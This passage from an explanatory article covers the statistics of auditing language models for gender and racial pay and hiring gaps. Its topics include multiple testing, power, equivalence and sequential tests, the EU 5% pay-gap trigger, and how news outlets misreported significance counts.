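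A few of the gaps would have been significant if tested alone. For example, Black applicants for loans received ratings 0.045 points higher than White applicants, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.074. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, but with 36 tests the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0014 to count as significant, unless others are also small.

Vohra and Ravikiran then calculated a detection floor, the smallest effect each test would detect 80% of the time. It equals about 2.8 standard errors, because the estimate of an effect that size is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in four audits out of five. For hiring ratings, the floor was 0.064 points, below the 0.090-point advantage in the aid study. For hiring rankings, it was 0.251 positions, nearly four times the 0.067-position penalty in the aid study. A real penalty of that size would have produced a significant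 result only about 12% of the time, so the original ranking result was almost no evidence against such a penalty.

They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

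The estimates follow the sizes of the planted effects, but the estimates for the two smallest effects, which are closest in size to those in dispute, were not statistically distinguishable from zero. A pay auditor can run the same check without sending another prompt, by reducing every female salary in a copy of the data by 1% and repeating the analysis. This check also exposes coding errors, which a power calculation cannot do.

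Collecting more replies will not reveal a model's preferences if the prompt hides them. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that differed only in the applicant's name, the models gave all four the same rank every time. The models did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The researchers therefore relied on rankings of applications that also differed in quality.

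For the strongest evidence, they ran equivalence tests with the aid study's effects as tolerances. In hiring, they ruled out a rating difference above 0.084 points, just below the tolerance of 0.090. The first ranking data were inconclusive (equivalence p = 0.325). After collecting 12,000 more ranked applications, they ruled out any difference above 0.052 positions (p = 0.013). For rankings in lending and triage, a penalty as large as the published one remains possible.

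The researchers disclose that they commissioned the extra rankings after seeing the first result. This does not undermine the conclusion, since the p-value of 0.013 would still be significant if each of the two analyses were allowed a 2.5% error rate. The choice of tolerance is a greater limitation, because a difference smaller than one in an earlier study could still matter to a job applicant.

The most striking demographic difference in the study resulted from a mistake, which the researchers caught. In one set of reworded prompts, Black applicants received an average rating of 3.01 and White applicants 3.43. The schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, and a larger sample with the same pairing would have made the false result more significant. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the difference almost disappeared.

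### The EU's 5% trigger

European law already has one threshold that an audit could use. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 requires some employers to review their pay together with workers' representatives if women's and men's average pay differs by at least 5% in any category of workers. Workers in a category do the same work or work of equal value, so a category is similar to an occupation in a pay audit. The directive does not cover pay recommended by models.

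Under the text from the Council of the EU, a 5% gap triggers the duty only if the employer has also failed to justify the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria and failed to correct it within six months of reporting it. The duty applies to employers who must report pay gaps, which will eventually include all those with at least 100 workers. The largest employers' first reports are due in 2027.

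According to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale*, 22 of the 27 EU member states had not fully adopted the pay transparency rules by mid-September 2026, more than three months after the deadline.

The trigger depends only on the size of the gap, with no significance test and no minimum number of workers in a category, so small categories can set it off by chance. Suppose an employer has ten categories, each with equal numbers of men and women, and pay within each category varies by 10% for reasons unrelated to sex.

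| Men and women in each category | Total workforce | Chance of a 5% gap in one category | Chance in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 100 | 43% | over 99% |
| 10 + 10 | 200 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 + 20 | 400 | 11% | 70% |
| 50 + 50 | 1,000 | 1% | 12% |

Almost every small employer would cross the threshold in at least one category without discriminating. That would be a serious flaw in a test for discrimination, but the trigger works more like a screen. The women in that category really do earn less (or more) than the men, whatever the reason, and the employer can explain or correct the difference before a joint review becomes compulsory.

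The 5% threshold is also not a tolerance in the sense used here, because the directive separately requires employers to correct unjustified pay differences of any size. An employer who pays women 4% less in every category avoids the joint review but still has a duty to pay equally.

A 5% tolerance would be far too generous in a pay audit of a language model. The average gap found by Geiger and colleagues was about a fifth of that, so it would pass. Because the candidates are identical, no difference in experience or performance can justify a gap. The auditor can also collect enough data to measure gaps well below 5%.

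### The cost of each error

A missed gap mainly hurts workers, who keep receiving lower offers. The developer may face legal claims later, and a regulator who cleared the model loses credibility.

A false alarm damages the developer's reputation and leads it to investigate and perhaps retrain the model. It also takes up a regulator's limited staff time. It can harm workers too, if the developer tries to correct a gap that doesn't exist and creates one in the opposite direction, or if employers abandon the model and return to managers who discriminate more.

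A simple rule turns these costs into a threshold. Let p be the probability that the gap exceeds the tolerance, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of ignoring a real gap. Acting is cheaper on average if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means that

p > F/(F + M).

Suppose a law firm uses a model to make 100 offers a year to female paralegals. Ignoring a gap of $1,500 per offer would cost the women $150,000 a year. A retest costs a few dollars, so it is worthwhile at almost any probability, p, that the gap is real. An investigation that would waste $50,000 if the gap were not real is worthwhile if p is above 25%. A public accusation that would cost an innocent developer $600,000 requires p above 80%.

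Partial pooling can estimate the probability that the true gap exceeds $700, which the p-value does not measure. If gaps across occupations average $500 with a standard deviation of $500, the original paralegal estimate shrinks from $1,500 to about $860, and the probability is about 65%. On these figures, the firm should retest and investigate, but nobody should accuse the developer yet.

Tang and colleagues similarly distinguish screening for a violation from certifying one, which needs stricter control of false positives because it can lead to penalties and expensive changes.

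Which error does more harm also affects who should have to prove what. A model passes a test against zero unless the auditor finds strong evidence of a gap, so the developer benefits from a small, noisy audit. An equivalence test gives the developer a reason to collect more data, because the model passes only if the data show that the gap is within the tolerance. That incentive makes the equivalence test better when a developer wants approval to sell a pay-setting tool. Testing whether the gap exceeds the tolerance is fairer when a regulator wants to impose a fine.

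The EU directive also requires an employer to prove that there was no pay discrimination once a worker establishes facts that suggest it. The employer bears the same burden of proof if it has not met its transparency duties, unless the breach was clearly unintentional and minor.

### Adding prompts until a result is significant

Because prompts are cheap, an auditor with a p-value of 0.08 may be tempted to collect another batch and test again. Each new test of the growing data raises the probability of getting a significant result by chance. The table assumes a model with no gaps and an auditor who stops testing an occupation as soon as its p-value falls below 0.05.

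| Equally spaced tests | Chance of a false positive in one occupation | Expected false positives in 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 14% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 19% | 5.4 |
| 20 | 25% | 6.9 |

An auditor who keeps collecting responses and retesting, with no limit on the number of tests, will eventually find a "significant" gap in every occupation, even where no real gap exists. Stopping at a significant result also exaggerates real gaps, because the auditor stops when the estimate happens to be high.

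One remedy is to plan the tests in advance and divide the 5% significance level among them, for example five tests at 1% each. Another is a sequential test, which stays valid however often the auditor checks. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) develops one for fairness audits, based on an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair.

The gambler starts with $1. The auditor first rescales the salaries to run from 0 to 1, for example by setting $40,000 to 0 and $100,000 to 1. After each new pair of replies, one for a man and one for a woman, the gambler's money is multiplied by

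1 + λ × (Y₁ − Y₀),

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the rescaled salaries for the man and the woman. The bet λ depends only on earlier pairs. If the man gets $74,000 and the woman $68,000, the difference is 0.1, and with λ = 0.5 the gambler's $1 becomes $1.05.

If the model treats men and women alike, the differences average zero and no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the gambler ever reaching $20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. The auditor can check after every pair and report a gap as soon as the total reaches $20. With a Bonferroni correction for 28 occupations, the target rises to $560. The 5% limit holds only if each pair uses new names, because repeated names would let the gambler profit from a few unusual ones.

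Chugg and colleagues also give a version with a tolerance. The gambler splits the money between two games, one betting that men receive too much and the other that women do. Each game subtracts the tolerance from the difference before calculating the payoff, so the gambler makes money on average only if the gap is larger than the tolerance. The number of replies needed depends mainly on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. Detecting a 2% gap takes roughly four times as many replies with a 1% tolerance as with none. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also combines sequential testing with a tolerance, for auditors who can send only a limited number of queries.

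Chugg and colleagues compared a test based on betting with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the permutation tests gave false positives more than half the time in some experiments. With a correction that halved the significance threshold after each batch, they usually took longer than the betting test to detect unfairness.

For a single audit, it is simpler to use the tolerance to set the number of names and then test once. Sequential tests are more useful for monitoring a model that its developer keeps updating. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test detected the change and kept its false-positive rate within the limit, while the corrected permutation tests sometimes exceeded their limit.

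## How to read a count of significant occupations

Suppose a newspaper reports that a model showed significant pay gaps in 4 of 28 occupations and gives no other figures. If the auditor used the 5% threshold, analysed each occupation correctly and counted every test, a reader can still work out how likely chance alone was to produce that result and roughly how many of the gaps are real.

### Comparing the count with chance

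If the model has no gaps and the tests are independent, the probability of exactly k significant results is

C(28, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(28 − k),

where C(28, k) is the number of ways to choose k occupations from 28. Adding up the probabilities for k = 4 and above gives 4.9%, so a count of 4 is just unusual enough to be evidence of a gap somewhere. Three or more significant results would occur in 16% of audits, and 12 or more in about one audit in 290 million.

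The table gives the smallest count that chance alone would reach less than 5% of the time.

| Number of tests | Expected by chance | Smallest unusual count | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 1.6% |
| 28 | 1.4 | 4 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 6 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 2.8% |

These figures overstate the evidence of bias when an audit uses the same names in every occupation, as Nghiem and colleagues did. If the estimated gaps in any two occupations have a correlation of 0.5, an unbiased model produces 4 or more significant results in about 12% of audits, so GPT-3.5's count of 4 is unremarkable. The probability of a count at least as high as Llama 3's count of 12 is about 1%, rather than one in 290 million.

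A count of 4 doesn't show that the model is fair either, because a model that recommends pay 0.1 standard deviations lower for women in all 28 occupations would also have an average count of 4.

### Tukey's higher criticism

The statistician John Tukey taught this way of testing a count in 1976. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell the story he used. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 significant results, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey called the idea "higher criticism" and proposed a z-score for the whole set of tests:

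z = √m × (share significant − 0.05)/√(0.05 × 0.95),

where m is the number of tests. He suggested treating a value of about 2 or more as evidence that the results as a whole are not due to chance. The psychologist's z-score is −0.4. For 28 occupations, a count of 4 gives 2.3 and a count of 12 gives 9.2.

The z-score exaggerates the evidence when there are few tests. A z-score of 2.3 normally corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.012, but the exact probability of 4 or more significant results is 0.049. The exact calculation is better for a typical pay audit.

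Donoho and Jin extended the idea by calculating the z-score at every threshold up to some limit and taking the largest. This requires all the p-values. In the invented audit used earlier to compare corrections, eight of the 28 p-values were below 0.05, which gives a z-score of 5.7. Three were at or below 0.0019, where chance would produce an average of only 0.05 p-values, which gives a z-score of 12.8. Searching through thresholds raises the maximum even when there are no gaps, so the auditor has to compare it with the maxima from simulated audits of an unbiased model.

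Higher criticism is designed for effects that are rare and weak. One of Donoho and Jin's examples is a bioweapon attack that has slightly raised the rate of a symptom in a few places, none of which stands out yet. They prove that, with enough tests, higher criticism detects such effects whenever the best possible test could, although it doesn't identify where they are.

### How many of the flagged gaps are false

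The average of at most 1.4 false positives is about a third of a count of 4 significant occupations and an eighth of a count of 12. These shares are rough and can be exceeded, because a single audit can have more than 1.4 false positives.

It is also pessimistic, because it assumes that none of the 28 occupations has a real gap. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, gives a way to estimate how many have none from the large p-values, which Kline and colleagues used for employers. If W is the number of p-values above some cutoff λ, the estimated number of occupations without a gap is

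m₀ = W/(1 − λ).

Suppose nine of the 28 p-values in the invented audit are above 0.5. Half of the occupations without a gap should have p-values that large, so about 9/0.5 = 18 occupations have no gap and the other 10 have real gaps. The expected number of false positives falls from 1.4 to 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, or 11% of the eight significant results.

A reader who has only the count can use the same formula with a cutoff of 0.05, because W is then the number of results that were not significant. The table applies the formula to the two models in the 2024 audit, again assuming independent tests.

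| | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant gaps | 4 | 12 |
| Not significant | 24 | 16 |
| Estimated occupations without a gap | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| Expected false positives | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Share of the count | 32% | 7% |

A low cutoff tends to overestimate the number of occupations without a pay gap, because every missed gap is counted as no gap. *Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons* describes the trade-off in raising the cutoff, which reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier because fewer p-values lie above the cutoff.

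With 28 occupations, the estimate of 18 in the example is considerably noisy, with a standard error of about 4. In the simulations in *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate*, Storey's estimates varied widely with few tests. They were also often biased, and the bias essentially disappeared only with more than 32 tests and strong effects.

### A lower limit on the number of real gaps

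A reader may want a firmer statement, such as "at least nine of these gaps are real". *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, by Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari, shows how to make such a statement with 95% confidence. The method, when applied to a count, rules out small numbers of real gaps one at a time.

Llama 3 has 12 significant results. If only eight occupations have real gaps, at least four of those results must be false positives among the other 20 occupations. The chance of four or more false positives in 20 independent tests is 1.6%, so the reader can reject eight. If nine occupations have real gaps, there must be at least three false positives among the other 19, and the chance of three or more is 6.7%. The reader can't reject nine, so nine is the lower limit on the number of occupations with real gaps.

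For GPT-3.5's count of 4, the same steps reject the hypothesis of zero real gaps but not the hypothesis of one, so the lower limit is one. With 28 independent tests, the lower limit for any count from 4 to 14 is the count minus three.

An auditor with all the p-values can often learn more than the count alone shows. Goeman and Solari apply the method to 16 possible side effects of a drug, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.50. Four are below 0.05, but none remains significant after a correction for the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate. But so many of the p-values are fairly small that, if the tests are independent, at least five of the ten side effects with the smallest p-values are real, though the method doesn't show which ones.

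The limit holds for any group of results the researcher picks after seeing the data. Goeman and Solari pick three digestive side effects and find that at least one is real. An auditor could do the same with healthcare jobs.

Doing this directly for 28 occupations would mean testing about 268 million combinations, but the paper gives shortcuts for common tests.

Goeman and Solari admit that independence is doubtful in their example, and it is doubtful in most pay audits too. The number of occupations that Holm's method flags is also a 95% lower limit on the number with real gaps, and it is valid even if the tests aren't independent. In the invented audit, Holm's method gives a lower limit of three, while the count of eight significant occupations gives five.

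### Counts and the size of gaps

A count of 12 significant occupations doesn't show whether the pay gaps are $50 or $5,000. The average of the significant gaps overstates their size, because an estimate that happens to be large is more likely to be significant.

The table shows this effect for audits with 160 names per group and a standard deviation of $6,000, as in the paralegal example.

| True gap | Chance of a significant result | Average size when significant |
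|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $1,570 |
| $600 | 14% | $1,660 |
| $1,200 | 43% | $1,810 |
| $1,800 | 76% | $2,070 |

The averages in the last column are too similar to be much use for judging the true gap. Even false positives average $1,570, because an estimate below about $1,320 can't be significant.

The 2024 audit suggests how large the problem is. GPT-3.5's four significant gaps averaged 1.13% of salary, while its average gap across the 16 occupations with US earnings data was 0.14%. Not all of this difference comes from selection, because the two figures cover different occupations. Physicians, for example, are among the four but not the 16, because their earnings are above the US survey's ceiling.

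Llama 3's average pay gap across the 16 occupations rose from 0.42% when the prompts gave only names to 1.01% when they included biographies. The average of the significant gaps alone fell from 3.75% to 1.17%, so a reader who saw only those two figures would conclude that biographies reduced the bias. The biography experiment had 20 times as many name-and-biography combinations, so much smaller gaps could reach significance and bring down the average of the significant ones.

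### Occupations that are not significant

A count of "4 of 28" doesn't show that the model treats men and women equally in the other 24 occupations. In an example from Goeman and Solari, four independent tests have p-values of 0.051, 0.064, 0.097 and 0.108, so the count of significant results is zero. But four p-values this small would seldom occur together by chance. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.008, so at least one effect is real. Leaving out any one of the four still gives a combined p-value of 0.023 or less, so at least two effects must be real.

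Readers could make the same mistake about whole models when reading a recent hiring audit. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four models to score résumés for 14 jobs and changed only the candidate's name. They used ten groups of 40 names, one for each gender in each of five racial or ethnic categories, which gave 45 pairs of groups to compare. After Holm's correction, 29 comparisons were significant for Nemotron-3-Ultra and none for MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B.

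Roy and colleagues warn that a lack of significant results doesn't show that a model is neutral. The warning is needed because their tests probably had little power. They don't give the total number of comparisons, but if they tested all 45 pairs of groups for each job, they ran at least 630 tests for each version of the résumés, and the strictest Holm cutoff was 0.00008 or lower. With 40 names per group, a t-test at that cutoff would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about 4% of the time.

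The count of 29 is also hard to interpret because the pairs overlap. If a model gives one of the ten groups lower scores than all the others, that single difference can produce nine significant pairs. Four such cases could account for all 29. One difference was substantial, though. Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

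The paper's introduction nevertheless reports "little or no bias in any of the LLMs we tested". This claim is too strong for the three models without significant results, and it contradicts the 29 significant results for the fourth.

### Comparing two models' counts

Two identical models can easily get different counts. Suppose both recommend salaries 0.2 standard deviations lower for women in all 28 occupations, and an auditor tests each model with a separate set of 160 names per group. Each model will have 12 significant gaps on average, but the two counts will differ by five or more in about one comparison out of five. On average, about 14 occupations will be significant for only one of the two models.

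Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, explain the error behind such comparisons. In their example, one estimate is 25 and another is 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, so there is little evidence that the true effects differ.

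The same thing can happen with results that look much further apart. Gelman's blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) considers two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. The difference between the two estimates is only about 1.1 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.28, although most researchers would call the first result strong evidence and ignore the second.

Suppose one model has a pay gap of $1,500 for paralegals (p = 0.026) and another has a gap of $600 (p = 0.37), each with a standard error of $671. The difference between the two gaps is $900, with a standard error of $949 and a p-value of 0.34. An auditor who used the same names for both models can make a more precise comparison by subtracting one model's salary from the other's for each name, then testing whether the result depends on gender.

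Testing whether two models' counts differ is less useful. Llama 3 has significant pay gaps in 12 of 28 occupations and GPT-3.5 in 4 of 28. Treating these results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.04, but the shared names make the true p-value larger. Even a clear difference in counts might mean only that one model's salaries vary less from name to name, which makes small gaps easier to detect.

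### The 111 significant pairs

The salary experiment by Sorokovikova and colleagues raises most of these problems. They asked four models, all since superseded, what salary a user should request in five fields at junior and senior level. In each of these ten settings, they compared two sexes, four ethnicities and three types of migrant, which gives 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 pairs, or 100 per model and 400 in total.

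| Comparison | Pairs tested | Expected significant by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Male and female | 40 | 2 |
| Ethnicities | 240 | 12 |
| Types of migrant | 120 | 6 |
| Total | 400 | 20 |

Of the 400 pairs, 111 were significant, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. On average, at most 18% of these 111 should be false positives, and the lower limit on the number of real differences is 89 if the tests are independent. They are not fully independent, because each ethnicity appears in three pairs, but this would lower the limit only slightly.

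The total of 111 significant pairs is much less informative about men and women, because only 40 of the 400 pairs compare the sexes and the paper doesn't report how many of those 40 are significant. In principle, it could be anywhere from none to all of them. The paper's charts show substantially lower salaries for women in some settings, and they are better evidence of a gender gap than the total.

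Sorokovikova and colleagues also suggest using each model's count as a measure of its bias. Mixtral 8x22B had 34 significant pairs, Qwen 2.5 Plus 30, Claude 3.5 Haiku 26 and GPT-4o Mini 21. A chi-square test of whether these counts differ gives a p-value of 0.20, so the counts don't support ranking the models. They also depend on the sample size, which was 30 replies for each persona.

In a follow-up, the researchers combined the highest-paid and lowest-paid categories into a "male Asian expatriate" and a "female Hispanic refugee". The first persona received significantly higher recommendations in 35 of 40 tests. Because the researchers collected new replies, choosing the most extreme categories did not create false positives. But few users resemble either persona, so this count doesn't describe the difference that a typical man and woman would see.

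The paper contrasts the salary results with those of a knowledge test, in which the models answered exam questions while playing different personas. Only 5 of the test's 720 comparisons were significant, and 2 remained so after a Bonferroni correction. These counts are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that salary advice shows substantially more bias than exam scores, though the conclusion may be true.

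Five significant results is far below the 36 that chance would produce if each test had a 5% false-positive rate, which suggests that most of the tests could hardly detect anything. Each comparison used McNemar's test on 100 questions. With the usual continuity correction, the test can't be significant at the 5% level unless the two personas' results differ on at least six questions. The models often gave nearly the same answers whatever the persona, so many comparisons probably had no chance of being significant.

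### How the news reported the 400 comparisons

News coverage described these mixed results as a uniform pattern. The university's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Gives Women Lower Salary Advice* (THWS, 2025), called the outcome "consistent". TNW wrote in *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) that language models "consistently advise women to ask for lower salaries than men". It did not mention the 400 comparisons or the 289 that were not significant.

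Women's Agenda's *AI chatbots often give gender biased salary advice* went further, reporting that dozens of similar tests had yielded "the same kind of biased advice". TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* more accurately reported that chatbots "often" suggest lower salaries to women and minorities.

TNW illustrated the finding with a request to OpenAI's o3, which recommended $280,000 to a woman and $400,000 to a man. The paper didn't test o3, and one reply for each sex can't show an average gap. The blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* objected that the figures were far from typical. When its author sent o3 the same prompt for each sex, the woman got the higher figure, which is equally weak evidence of a gap in the other direction.

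### What an audit should publish

Most of these problems arise because readers don't have the figures they need. An auditor already has nearly all of them.

| Published figure | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The number of tests of each kind, including unreported ones | Compare each count with chance |
| Every gap, with its direction, standard error and exact p-value | Apply their own correction or tolerance, and estimate how many gaps are real |
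| The number of names, prompt wordings and replies, and how the analysis handles repeated names | Judge whether the standard errors are too small |
| How often randomly shuffled gender labels give a count at least as high | Compare the count with chance without assuming independence |
| The average gap and the estimated spread of the true gaps, with confidence intervals | See how large the gaps are without the effect of selection |
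| The smallest gap that each test would detect 80% of the time | Interpret results that are not significant |
| The difference between models' gaps, with a confidence interval | Compare models |

The individual salaries should be available for download too, since other researchers may want to group the names or occupations differently.

The headline can give the average gap first and the count second. For an invented audit, it might read: "The model recommended salaries 0.8% lower for women on average across 28 occupations (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.3%). The gap was significant in 12 occupations, and in 11 of those the model recommended lower pay for women. When we repeatedly shuffled the gender labels, 1% of the shuffles produced significant gaps in 12 or more occupations."
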